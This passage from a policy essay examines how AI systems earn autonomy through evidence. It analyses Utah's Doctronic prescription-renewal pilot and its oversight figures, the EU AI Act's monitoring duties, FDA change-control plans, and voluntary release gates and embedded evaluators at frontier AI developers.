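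The agreement is weakest on what counts as passing. It lists benchmarks for the first phase, including how often doctors agree with the system and how often a renewal reaches the pharmacy, but sets no pass marks. Two benchmarks for the last phase, patient satisfaction and speed, don't measure safety. None of the benchmarks tests reviewers with planted faults, so if doctors often agree with the system, it could be because the system is good or because they have stopped looking closely. Doctronic also plans to use clinical outcomes to train the system further, so 250 prescriptions may cover several versions of the software.

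### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

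For every 1,000 requests, the system would have recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor would have approved 655 and questioned 65. The second would have approved about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor accepted. These 22 aren't necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may only have wanted a recent blood test.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer measure would also send the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. A more useful comparison appears in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical licensing board, which report that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of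 the disagreement with the system reflects differences between doctors. But if the doctors saw the system's recommendation before deciding, anchoring may have increased their agreement with it.

The system's errors seem to lean towards caution. Doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Doing so would probably let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped, and the existing record would no longer describe the system in use.

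About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase, so there were no results from the system acting alone.

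### Who checks, and who pays?

Doctronic's own doctors review the renewals and supply the data. The company must send the state monthly reports with the number of approvals and refusals, how often doctors agreed, complaints, and any harm it learns of. Utah must by law audit the company during the trial. The state has also started an independent evaluation and told the medical board that a third party would validate the reported figures.

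Patients pay Doctronic $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a doctor's time, $4 buys less than two and a half minutes of review. If Doctronic's doctors read carefully, the company probably loses money on every renewal in the first phase. In the last phase, even a 20-minute review of 5–10% of cases would cost an average of $1.67 to $3.33 per renewal. Doctronic therefore has a strong reason to want promotion, so it matters that the state decides whether to grant it.

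Responsibility for mistakes is less clear than the state's assurances suggest. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. The state also stresses that every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber, relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about what Doctronic owes if errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny that the first version received.

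### The medical board's objection

The strongest opposition came from the state's own medical regulators. In a letter of April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

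The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the trial was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. It also says that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state can change or cancel the trial at any time. In a footnote, it rebukes the board for acting outside a public meeting.

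The state's argument is reasonable for the first phase if the reviewers stay alert, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later phases. Those plans were also less settled than they looked. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

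The board's protest seems to have changed how Utah approves new trials. The state set up a working group with the board, and in October it authorised three more companies. One of them, Nolla Health, uses AI to diagnose acne and choose a cream or gel. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the board before getting approval and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Nolla's conditions are also more exact, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes.

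| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every case beforehand | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark | None in the agreement | 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a case that the system must hand to a doctor because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug, for example because she is pregnant. Whether Doctronic's results would meet Nolla's pass mark depends on the definition of agreement. They would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%).

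A system could also meet Nolla's pass mark by luck if the first stage ends after 100 patients. If doctors would agree with it 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of scoring 95% or better. The condition on hard stops is stricter in principle, but few patients may test it. If ten of the 100 should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all ten, that result rules out only miss rates above about 26%.

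Nolla's trial does have a clear rule for demotion. After a severe injury, data breach or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this rule for its newer trials of diagnosis and treatment, but not for prescription renewals, where the state itself has to intervene.

### Europe's duty to watch

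The EU's AI Act works differently from Utah's trials and will bind far more organisations. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires operators to assign competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

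None of these articles makes a system's autonomy depend on its record. Before launch, the Act does require the developer to test the system against measures set in advance and declare that it complies. For most of the Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the developer assesses compliance itself. Once the system is on the market, the Act allows it as much autonomy on its first day as in its fifth year. The operator must watch the system, but need not start with a small number of cases or show a good record before expanding its use.

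The duty to watch also depends on people who do it badly. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but urging Mackworth's watchers to do better didn't help them, and the article sets no minimum detection rate. The Act is stricter about one especially sensitive use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although adding a second searcher didn't help people find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments.

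These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review. An insurer's claims software might also fall outside these duties, because the list includes software that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance but doesn't expressly mention claims decisions by private insurers.

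Under the Act, developers and operators pay for the monitoring, and national authorities can investigate a dangerous system and order it off the market. Such an order is a form of demotion, but the Act leaves the operator to decide whether to promote a system.

### Updates approved in advance

American medical device law addresses the problem that a device's past record becomes less reliable after an update. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs new clearance from the FDA. Since a 2022 change in the law, manufacturers have instead been able to ask the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device.

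Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, what results it must achieve, and the risks the changes could bring. Suppose a program reads scans from two makes of scanner and the manufacturer wants to add a third. If the plan covers this change and the new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If the new version fails, or the change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

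This makes each update conditional on evidence, and the manufacturer can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results. But the manufacturer runs and pays for the tests, and the FDA doesn't check the results before each release. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use. The EU's Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer settled in advance. An insurer would want rules like these for how a system may change, as well as rules like Utah's phases for how much it may do alone.

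### Gates for frontier AI

The developers of the most capable models have mostly set their own conditions for release. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026, and gave ordinary customers a version with tighter safeguards. This release is staged by who may use the model. Choosing trustworthy customers makes misuse less likely, but it provides no evidence about what Astra will do during a long task. OpenAI also decides for itself when to widen access.

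In the same month, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before a training run may continue. This would add a check before release, where the Hugging Face attack showed that one was needed. The developer would also have to justify continuing, instead of waiting for someone to find a reason to stop. How much the requirement achieved would depend on who judged the case, and OpenAI made that judgment itself when it resumed training in October.

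Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. Embedded evaluators could see warning signs that outside testers miss when given three days with a finished model. The best evidence so far that such access is useful comes from METR and Redwood, which found weaknesses during their trial review at OpenAI. But a company can give evaluators full access without giving them a say in its decisions.

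The White House accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring its terms. A state law such as Illinois's audit law can bind the companies it covers. But even a compulsory audit makes autonomy conditional on evidence only if a bad result limits what the developer may do. The FAA, for example, counts engine shutdowns, and an airline with too many can't fly the longer route. If a developer may release its next model whatever the auditor finds, the audit is closer to the EU's duty to monitor.
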